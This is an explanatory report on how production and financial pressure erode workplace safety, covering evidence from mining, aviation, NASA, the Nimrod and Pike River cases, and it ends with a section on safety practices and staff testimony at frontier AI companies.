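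Nobody can randomly assign financial or production pressure to companies, and ordinary comparisons between companies can mislead. Factories with heavy machinery are dangerous, and their owners can borrow a lot because machinery makes good collateral. Debt and injuries would therefore go together even if debt harmed nobody. Financial losses and injuries can go together because bad management causes both, or because injuries cost money. Comparisons can also hide a real effect. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) points out that well-managed mines may be both safer and more productive, which would make it look as if output never competes with safety.

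The better studies use outside events, such as a change in world metal prices, that alter the production pressure on a firm for reasons unrelated to its safety.

They also help separate two claims that people often merge. One is that high demand raises risk because managers speed up work and spend less time on safety. The other is that financial distress raises risk because companies have too little money for safety. A company with plenty of orders usually has plenty of cash, so the two claims tend to predict opposite results in an economic boom. Earlier research seemed to support both, since injury rates rose in booms but individual firms had more injuries when their profits were low.

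### Metal prices and mine injuries

The best evidence on high demand comes from Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, who studied metal mines in the United States. In their model, a mine chooses its output and its safety equipment to maximise profit:

- Profit = (price × output) − (cost per accident × accidents) − (cost of equipment × amount of equipment)

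Accidents rise with output and fall with training and equipment. Training takes hours away from production, so a mine that produces more trains less. A higher metal price then affects accidents in three ways:

- Change in accidents = increase from faster production + increase from less training − decrease from better equipment

The last term is there because a mine that earns more can finance equipment more cheaply. In the model, the total can be positive or negative. But if a mine receives extra money while the price of its own metal stays the same, only the last term applies, and accidents should fall.

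Charles and colleagues combined world prices for 16 metal commodities with quarterly records from about 2,550 mines between 1983 and 2015. More than two-thirds of the mines produced gold. A single American mine is too small to move a world price, so its safety record could not have caused the price changes. The researchers compared each mine with itself a year earlier and removed changes common to all the mines.

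When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, the mine's working hours rose by 0.33% in the next quarter and injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. At that rate, if the price doubled, injuries per worker would rise by about 11%. A mine with 100 full-time workers and the average injury rate would have roughly one more injury every 14 months.

New workers account for part of the rise. Injuries among people with less than six months at the mine increased about three times as much as injuries among longer-serving workers, much as Cooke's Westray model would predict. But injuries also rose among experienced workers. Pay is an unlikely explanation, since piece rates were rare in these mines and the researchers found no sign that bonuses varied with metal prices.

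Routine government inspections provide evidence about the safeguards themselves. A 1% price rise led to 0.13% more violations of safety and health rules. Violations that inspectors attributed to high negligence rose by only 0.05%. This is a partial test of Rasmussen's prediction that defences decay under pressure, although he wrote mainly about pressure to cut costs, and these mines were under pressure to produce more.

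The timing fits gradual drift less well. Prices five and nine quarters earlier had almost no effect on current injuries once the researchers controlled for the latest price. If each boom had permanently weakened safety practices, injuries should have stayed high for longer. The mines seem to have become more dangerous while prices were high and recovered afterwards. This pattern does not rule out slow decay in safeguards that have little effect on everyday injuries.

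To isolate the effect of extra income, Charles and colleagues studied companies that mined more than one metal. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine and the price of silver rises, it can spend some of the extra income on the gold mine, but an hour of gold production is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the prices of metals from a company's other mines reduced a mine's injury rate by 0.021%. Prices of metals that the company did not produce had no such effect.

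Extra money made mines safer, but when the money came from a higher price for the mine's own metal, the incentive to produce more outweighed this benefit and injuries rose. Stand-alone mines had more to gain from higher earnings because they could not draw on cash from other mines in a group. Their injuries rose by 0.074% for each 1% increase in the price, compared with 0.164% at mines in larger groups. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

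### Firms short of money

Cohn and Wardlaw tested the claim about distress across many industries. They matched government injury surveys for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 listed companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Later changes in debt did not predict current injuries, which is some evidence that injuries were not causing the debt.

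Their results for cash were weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time. Cohn and Wardlaw warned against treating even the result for debt as strong evidence of cause and effect. They then turned to three events that changed some firms' cash flow and not others':

| Event | Firms affected | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
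|---|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday, 2004 | Firms with foreign profits, which they could bring home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | 8.7% lower with more cash | Firms with foreign profits may differ in unrecorded ways |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due when lenders stopped refinancing | 11.9% higher with less cash | The two groups' injury rates were already moving differently |
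| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces whose owners also produced oil | 8.4% lower with more cash | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 firms |

The percentages are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, a large change equal to almost 15% of a firm's assets. The tax holiday gave firms a little over a quarter of that, so it reduced injuries by about 2.4%. All three events had effects in the same direction, and each affected different firms, so an unrelated cause is unlikely to explain them all.

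Some other studies also link financial pressure to worse safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite research from the 1990s that found serious airline accidents were more likely when operating margins were low, and a study of Chinese coal mining in which deaths rose with company debt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries increased after companies broke the terms of their loans. Such a breach gives lenders more influence over how a company operates, and the paper's explanation is that they use it to press for cost cuts.

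By contrast, a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of US safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that the study did not compare each firm with itself over time. They add that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. BP's removal of the second control-room operator at Texas City could be an example.

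### Pressure from the stock market

A profitable company can still fall a few cents short of the earnings that stock-market analysts have forecast, and its share price can drop sharply as a result. eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used workplace injury records from 2002 to 2011 to compare firms that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After the researchers allowed for other differences, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm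 met or narrowly beat its forecast.

Firms that narrowly reached the forecast had also increased their employees' workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, the spending that managers can most easily postpone. Both mechanisms can therefore operate at once in a firm that has neither a boom in orders nor a financial crisis. The true effect of trying to reach the forecast could be larger than the measured difference, because firms that drove their staff hard and still missed are counted among those that missed. But firms were not assigned to the two groups at random, and those that narrowly reached the forecast may be unusual in other respects.

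*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where the firm's own governance was weak or few workers in the industry belonged to unions. Managers at firms with more analysts were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. These findings are compatible with evidence that pressure to meet analysts' forecasts can harm safety. Outside scrutiny may generally make managers more careful, while a forecast just within reach gives them a reason to cut corners that quarter.

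### Do safety and productivity compete?

Production pressure would be unlikely to harm safety if firms could always become safer and more productive at once. Gowrisankaran and colleagues looked for a trade-off between the two in US underground coal mines from 2000 to 2014. Five disasters in that period each killed at least five people, and the researchers studied how other mines in the same state operated afterwards. They assumed that a nearby disaster makes managers expect worse consequences from a future accident, through public anger, penalties or a new sense of the danger.

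In the second year after a disaster, output per hour at other mines was 11% below the sample average, and the rate of less severe accidents was 18% below it. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%, which suggests that companies moved effort from digging to supervision. Inspectors did not pay more attention to these mines, so the change probably came from the companies.

The fall in deaths was much larger, at 80%, but that estimate is less reliable. The death rate was also unusually low in three of the eight quarters before a disaster, when the disaster could not yet have affected it. There were only five disasters, and the estimates changed between versions of the research. The abstract of an earlier version by Gowrisankaran and colleagues gave falls of 23% in less severe accidents and 68% in deaths, and reported only "limited evidence" of lower productivity.

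Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued the added safety at $1.93 per hour worked and the lost output at $4.84. But they left out the five mines that had disasters, where 68 of the period's 295 deaths occurred. If deaths in disasters fell in proportion to other deaths, the benefit would rise to about $2.44 an hour, still about half the value of the lost output. Avoiding the mine damage and lost production that follow a disaster would add to the benefit.

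*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) also found a trade-off between safety and productivity in coal mining. After penalties for the most serious violations, injuries fell by 20% and output per miner fell by 6%.

Nuclear power provides the main contrary case. Around the year 2000, about half of America's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at reactors that were not sold. She found that the sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later raised several problems with this result. Hausman (2019) responded to them in *Comment*, but the improvement is less certain than her original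 paper suggests.

Hausman (2014) argued in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* that managers of these reactors had a financial reason to avoid safety incidents. A reactor shut down by a fault earns nothing, so pressure to generate electricity is also pressure to keep the equipment sound. At Westray, by contrast, methane and dust seldom stopped work, and managers neglected them. Production pressure is probably least harmful where poor safety quickly reduces output.

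Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite some studies of mining, logging and construction that found that better training and more attention from managers could raise both safety and output. These findings are consistent with a trade-off in coal, because a badly run mine may be able to improve both, while a mine that has already made the easy improvements has to give up some output for more safety. A trade-off can also be temporary. A study that measured only the first few months of a capability trap, before output fell, would find a trade-off between safety and output.

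### Injuries that nobody reports

Most of these studies count injuries that employers have recorded, and production pressure can affect how many injuries are recorded as well as how many occur. Suppose a plant has 100 injuries in a calm year and staff report 80% of them. In a year of heavy pressure, it has 133 injuries, but staff are too busy or too afraid to report more than 60%. The official count would be about 80 in both years, even though injuries rose by a third.

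The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Workers who fear for their jobs in a slump may keep quiet about injuries, then report them more freely when demand is strong and dismissal is less likely. A boom would then seem to cause injuries when it only caused more reports. This was a serious concern for the study of metal prices, so Charles and colleagues repeated the analysis with injuries that are hard to hide. Traumatic injuries, which come from a single obvious event, rose with prices, and so did injuries that led to death, permanent disability or time off work. Violations, which government inspectors record, also rose, though a company can mislead inspectors too, as happened at Upper Big Branch.

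Reporting is a greater concern in the study of coal disasters. After a disaster nearby, managers who feared blame may have had fewer accidents, or may have recorded fewer of the less severe ones. Less severe accidents fell clearly, but the rate of severe accidents (deaths and permanent disabilities) showed no consistent significant change. Gowrisankaran and colleagues noted that US government figures may undercount non-fatal injuries, and they had no other data to correct them with. The effect on less severe accidents could therefore be smaller than 18%.

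Cohn and Wardlaw found that debt also predicted injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day. The three cash-flow events gave less consistent results for these injuries, perhaps because there were too few of them.

### From common injuries to rare disasters

Most of the recorded injuries are strains, falls and cuts, and Texas City's injury rate improved while its process safeguards deteriorated. An 11% rise in injuries when metal prices double therefore does not imply an 11% rise in the risk of an explosion. The increase in explosion risk could be smaller, because a faster pace can tire workers without affecting engineered safeguards. It could also be much larger, because production pressure can weaken several layers of defence at once.

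Disasters are too rare for researchers to measure directly how production pressure affects them. If mines spent half their time under heavy pressure, and that pressure doubled the chance of a disaster, then on average two-thirds of disasters would happen under heavy pressure, compared with half if pressure had no effect. A study would need about 70 disasters to have a good chance of detecting that difference. US underground coal mines had roughly one disaster every three years between 2000 and 2014, and at that rate 70 disasters would take about 200 years.

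The studies of airlines and Chinese coal mines come closest to measuring major accidents, because they count serious accidents and deaths. Both examine shortages of money, but neither used an outside event to isolate the effect. The most relevant evidence on high demand is the rise in safety violations at metal mines. Mine safety rules cover explosives, ventilation and unstable ground as well as the causes of everyday injuries, but the main results combine all violations, so they do not show whether breaches of the rules against major hazards increased.

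Researchers could narrow the gap in the evidence by applying the same method to the warning signs of disasters. World prices for oil products and chemicals also move for reasons outside any one plant's control, so a study could test whether leaks, overdue inspections and disabled alarms become more common when those prices rise. These problems occur often enough for statistical analysis, and they are much more closely linked to explosions than injuries such as sprained backs are.

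## Measures against erosion and the evidence for them

The strongest evidence is for safeguards that reduce everyday injuries, because these injuries are common enough to count. These safeguards include government inspections and the publication of safety records, both of which put outside pressure on managers. The evidence for measures against disasters is weaker and comes mostly from organisations that adopted them after an accident.

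### Inspections and published safety records

Inspections make it more expensive to leave hazards uncorrected, and inspectors may notice problems that staff have come to accept. The effect is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had many injuries, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects.

California's regulator avoided this bias by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of compensation claims by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial. In a review of the study,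 the US Department of Labor rated its causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers had to build the comparison group by matching because they did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its names.

The same researchers then studied a federal programme that had assigned inspections by lottery among 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports that each inspection prevented about 0.8 serious injuries over four years, a fall of 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger benefit of 2.4 serious injuries prevented over five years, or 9%. The estimate of 0.8 was conservative because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the comparison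 group too. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400, so preventing a serious injury cost it between $1,400 and $4,300.

These results may not carry over to explosions. The federal programme selected workplaces by their injury rates, the same criterion that kept inspectors away from Texas City until people had died there. Companies can also prepare for an inspection, as the operator of Upper Big Branch did by warning its crews.

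Publishing safety records works through investors. Since 2010, US law has required mining companies registered with the stock-market regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law mainly changed who was likely to see them. In a draft abstract for *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues reported that citations and injuries both fell by about 11% compared with mines whose owners did not have to report. They also found some evidence of lower productivity, which fits the trade-off that Gowrisankaran and colleagues found in coal mining.

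Share prices reacted when mining companies disclosed citations, which gives managers a financial reason to avoid citations. But Congress passed the requirement to disclose them a few months after the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, whose owner was a listed company. The explosion alone may have led investors to watch other listed mining companies more closely.

### Independent safety authority

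In the space shuttle programme, the managers responsible for cost and schedule also decided whether the vehicle had to meet its technical requirements. As a result, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the programme had waived its requirements for 3,233 of the 4,222 tracked hazards that could destroy the shuttle and its crew. It had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

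Reviewers had been asking NASA for an independent check since the Challenger disaster:

| Year | Reviewer | Finding | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Presidential Commission | NASA needed a safety office with direct authority, independent of its programmes | It created the office without direct authority, and safety staff still depended on the programmes for money |
| 1990 | General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress | Safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw | It did not centralise the funding |
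| 1999 | Shuttle Independent Assessment Team | Safety staff were not independent enough, and the desire to cut costs was eroding risk management | It set up a team, which emphasised better communication |
| 2002 | Task force supported by the RAND Corporation | No independent safety function could halt a critical part of a mission | Columbia was lost the next year |

The Columbia board recommended a technical authority funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly, and it would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. This would interrupt the normalisation of deviance, because the people who want to fly could no longer redefine a problem as acceptable. Under this arrangement, shuttle managers could not have downgraded the foam loss to an "action item" on their own.

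The board based its advice partly on the US Navy. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme, in which a separate organisation checks that submarines meet their safety requirements. Managers cannot change a requirement without that organisation's approval. The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies US Air Force rockets before launch. Rockets in that programme failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. However, these figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two sectors may have flown rockets of different types and ages.

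NASA's first version gave "warrants" to individual experts. By May 2005 its chief engineer had delegated his authority to 44 of them, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). Headquarters paid for their work, and they ranked equally with programme managers on questions of human safety. SpaceRef reported that a task group assessing NASA's readiness to fly again thought the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

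In 2006 NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved technical authority into the existing engineering departments. This gave the decisions to people who knew the hardware but also worked more closely with the programmes. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the remaining protections as separate funding and performance appraisals signed by engineering managers. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* shows that the technical authorities still approve waivers, while the programme manager remains responsible for safety.

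The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. That is weak evidence for the reform, because at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%.

Boeing's Starliner capsule provides less encouraging evidence. Five thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. NASA's investigators later found that the programme's culture "prioritized provider success over technical rigor", according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). They also blamed a hands-off contract that limited NASA's view of the capsule's development. The Columbia board had similarly criticised NASA for cutting the shuttle's mandatory inspection points by more than half. A technical authority can refuse a waiver only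 if it learns that something falls short of a requirement.

*Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (NASASpaceFlight, 2026) reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called decision-making and leadership the "most troubling failure" at Starliner. Yet NASA's refusal to bring the crew home in a doubtful capsule was more cautious than its decisions in 1986 and 2003. The published accounts don't show how much the technical authority contributed to that refusal.

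### The right to stop work

An independent authority is far from most of the work, so many companies also let any employee stop a job that looks dangerous. This provides a check when pressure is strongest. It also reverses the burden of proof, because someone must then show that it is safe to resume.

The right to stop work is easy to grant but can be expensive to use. Suppose a worker smells gas and stops a job, at a cost of $20,000. If one smell in 100 precedes a $10 million explosion, stopping avoids an expected loss of $100,000, so it is the correct decision. But 99 times out of 100 nothing would have happened, and the worker will seem to have wasted $20,000. A supervisor who judges stoppages by their outcomes will soon discourage workers from stopping jobs.

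NASA officials told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board found that people sometimes disregarded these "time outs", and nobody called one over the foam. Westray's miners had a legal right to refuse dangerous work, but many believed they would lose their jobs if they used it.

The practice seems to work better on US aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could suspend flight operations, and had a duty to do so in an emergency. Officers did not punish a sailor who turned out to be wrong. The study described only a few ships and did not measure how many accidents this prevented, but the practice it described addresses the fear of being punished for stopping work. Other organisations could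 start by counting their stoppages, since a busy site that has had none in a year may have workers who are afraid to act.

### Confidential incident reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

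Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts. In return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

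Reporting can correct the false sense of safety that develops during a period without accidents, because it reveals failures that did no harm. How much it reduces accidents is unknown. The number of reports is a poor guide to this effect, as in Cooke's model, and every US airline has had access to the reporting system since it began, which leaves no US airlines without access for comparison. Dekker's objection also applies, because staff will not report a practice that has come to look normal.

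Reports are useless if nobody acts on them. NASA had an anonymous reporting system for its own staff too, but the Columbia board found that dissenting views still had trouble reaching the top of the agency. At the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, the inquiry examined 1,083 incident reports from the workforce. Managers had investigated incidents haphazardly and wrote off the backlog about a month before the mine exploded, according to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*, a summary of the inquiry's findings.

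### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil installation after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must identify the major hazards and show how it controls them, and the regulator decides whether to accept the case. In principle, this protects safeguards from a percentage budget cut, because the operator has already written down which safeguards its argument depends on. But a written case does not by itself reveal the unnoticed breakdowns that Hoffman and Wilkinson described.

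Production pressure can lead people to write a safety case to support a conclusion they already hold. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 men on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger built into the design decades before. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had missed this danger in the safety case it completed shortly before the accident.

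Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but had given its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence team and its outside adviser, QinetiQ, did not challenge BAE's work properly. Those involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also described how years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, including a target to reduce logistics costs by 20%, had distracted people from airworthiness.

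The Nimrod Review proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. It also recommended making them shorter and having people who knew the equipment write them. Both ideas are sensible, but the loss of the Nimrod cannot show whether they work. Britain introduced safety cases offshore after Piper Alpha, but it also moved offshore safety to a new regulator, so the offshore record does not settle how much safety cases help.

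### Directors' duties after Pike River

The Pike River mine exploded on 19 November 2010, killing 29 men. The mine was its owner's only source of revenue, and the company was short of cash and behind on production. It offered miners a bonus of $13,000 for reaching a production target by late September, and the bonus shrank each week after that. In the 48 days before the explosion, staff filed 21 reports of methane at explosive levels.

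The company's directors knew little of this. They assumed managers would tell them about any serious problem, and did not check whether the mine's safety systems worked. Nobody showed them a July 2010 insurance survey that warned of a possible gas explosion. Four days before the disaster, the mine manager told them methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem. The manager was the sixth in 26 months, so the board was also relying on people who'd had little time to learn the mine.

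New Zealand responded with the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which gave company directors and chief executives a personal duty of due diligence. They had to understand the hazards of the business, ensure it had the resources and procedures to control them, and verify that people were using those resources. The duty to verify addresses the failure at Pike River most directly, since a director could no longer rely on an absence of bad news. A reckless breach carried up to five years in prison.

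In November 2024 a district court convicted the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland of failing in his duty, after a falling container killed a dockworker in 2020. The port had extensive safety procedures, and the main question in the case was whether he had done enough to find out how people worked in practice. A board can still formally comply with such a law by asking the same managers for more reports. The directors of a mining company would learn more by sending someone who does not answer to the mine manager to read the gas records. New Zealand changed its law, its regulator and its mining rules within a few years, so no one can isolate the effect of the directors' duty from its accident figures.

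### Canada's Westray law

Canada responded to the Westray mine disaster with a new criminal law. Prosecutors had charged the mine's owner and two managers with manslaughter and criminal negligence, but a judge halted the trial because the prosecution had withheld evidence. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1998 because they did not expect to win. Lobbying by miners, families and unions led to the new law, which took effect in 2004 (Campkin, 2023, *Westray survivor shares safety advice for today’s workforce 31 years after tragedy*).

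Before the Westray law, a court could generally convict a company of criminal negligence only if one of its most senior people was personally at fault. The law lets a court add together the acts of several employees, as long as a senior officer fell far short of the care expected. It also requires anyone who directs work to take reasonable steps to prevent injury. In theory, this makes it harder for a company to escape conviction when responsibility is spread over many people.

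Prosecutors have seldom used the law. They brought fewer than 20 cases in its first ten years, while Canadian compensation boards accepted claims for roughly 1,000 work-related deaths a year. Many of those deaths came from old exposures to asbestos and similar hazards, but the chance of prosecution after a fatal accident was still very small. In the best-known case, a project manager in Toronto let six men work on a suspended platform that he knew had only two lifelines. The platform broke on Christmas Eve 2009 and four men died. The manager received three and a half years in prison, and an appeal court raised his employer's fine from $200,000 to $750,000.

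That case involved one manager and an obvious danger. The law has done less to hold accountable the boards whose budgets and targets shape such decisions from a distance. It also applies only after someone has been hurt, so it relies on deterrence, which is weak when the risk of prosecution is tiny. Gordon Walsh, the Westray survivor, told Campkin that the circumstances behind the disaster still exist in many operations.

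### Can any organisation stay safe under pressure?

All these measures assume that a well-run organisation can prevent disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow denied this for certain technologies in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that a system will eventually have a major accident if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody can fully foresee and its failures spread faster than people can stop them.

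The two properties require opposite kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but failures that spread fast require strict central control. Perrow thought no organisation could provide both. Adding safeguards might make matters worse, because each one creates new interactions. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

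High-reliability researchers, including La Porte and Roberts, reply that some organisations do combine central control with local decision-making. An aircraft carrier has a rigid chain of command, but its crew hands decisions to the people with the most relevant knowledge when the pace rises. Such organisations also train constantly and look hard for small failures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used high-reliability research to describe the culture NASA needed, and took from Perrow the warning that extra layers of protection are not always the best choice.

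Existing evidence does not settle the dispute. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the history of US nuclear weapons and found many more near-disasters than the military's good safety record suggested. He thought this favoured Perrow's view, but an optimist can reply that none of those incidents led to an accidental nuclear detonation. The refinery study that Cooke cited also gives some support to Perrow's view, but its data were too poor to be conclusive.

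Long safe records are also less conclusive than they look. By 2003 the US Navy had run its reactors for 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is compatible with a true rate as high as one accident in about 1,800 reactor-years, or one every 18 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The Navy does not sell anything, and the Columbia board described its SUBSAFE program as relatively immune to budget pressure. SUBSAFE's success therefore shows that safety can last where funding is protected, but it is much weaker evidence about a company fighting for market share.

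A fair test would compare organisations that run the same technology under different management. Researchers would have to rate the management before seeing the accident record, because otherwise they could call any organisation reliable until it failed. If serious near-misses were about equally common under good and bad management, Perrow would be right that the technology matters more than the management. If well-managed organisations had far fewer, and kept that advantage after a budget cut or a surge in demand, the high-reliability researchers would have the better case. Both sides could accept a result in between, since good management can make accidents much rarer without ruling them out. They would then disagree mainly about which technologies are too dangerous to run even at the lower accident rate.

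## Production pressure and safety practice at AI companies

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The evidence on how production pressure affects their safety work is recent and mostly concerns OpenAI. No public inquiry comparable to the House Committee's investigation of Boeing has reported on any of them, so the evidence varies in quality. It includes company publications, signed statements, press reports based on unnamed sources, and inference. A signed statement shows only what its author alleges, which may be wrong.

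### Revenue, investors and rivals

The commercial stakes are large and growing fast. In early 2026, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, based on recent sales. By the end of July, that figure had passed $65 billion, according to a single unnamed source cited by Reuters. If a new model would add 10% to revenue of that size, each week's delay in releasing it would cost about $125 million in revenue.

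Investors add to the pressure because training the next model costs more than most developers earn. Gallagher cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard such commitments once they became inconvenient. They inferred this from the economics of the industry, before there was much evidence to test it.

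Competition makes delay more expensive because customers can move to a rival's model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cited competition as a reason for weakening the company's safety policy in 2026. At least one company has therefore acknowledged the pressure, but its effect on safety work is harder to establish.

### Staff testimony since 2024

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Leike was describing production pressure, because safety research and product development at OpenAI drew on the same supply of computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

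The next month, nine current and former OpenAI employees made a similar complaint to The New York Times. They said the company was putting profits and growth first, according to the NZ Herald's version of the report.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI works by trial and error, adding safeguards after problems appear, and that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that he also blamed a culture focused on rapid development. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises the essay and OpenAI's response that it continues to improve its safety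 measures.

These accounts are documented, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Still, people in different jobs have made the same complaint over more than two years, so a few personal quarrels are unlikely to explain all of it. Boeing's survey of its delegated staff about undue pressure is a better kind of evidence, but no frontier developer appears to have published anything similar. The nearest equivalent is a 2026 petition asking the US government to slow AI development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. Jasmine Wang, who signed it, guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. The petition shows that many employees think the industry is moving too fast, but it does not show that their own safety work suffered.

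In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. They dispute this, and Balesni called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that all three had publicly expressed alarm about AI. OpenAI said that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

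*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, gave their version of events. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators of a serious incident, working under policies that the company was still writing. Balesni had been discussing joint safety commitments with other companies, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says she still had access to an executive's email account after helping with recruitment, accidentally opened a sensitive email there, and reported it within minutes.

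The public evidence does not settle who is right, and neither side's account mentions a release schedule. The dismissals matter mainly for their effect on other employees. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak or work as they had before, but that until the dismissals, staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. That is favourable evidence about OpenAI's earlier culture from people with strong reason to criticise the company.

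### Less time for testing

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its new safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, although staff expected the model to pass. Windows Central noted the claim, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests.

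OpenAI partly confirmed the report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, a representative of the testing team conceded that the time had been compressed but said the team had completed the tests. A company spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners. The claim that the timetable was short is therefore well supported, but it is unknown whether longer testing would have found anything.

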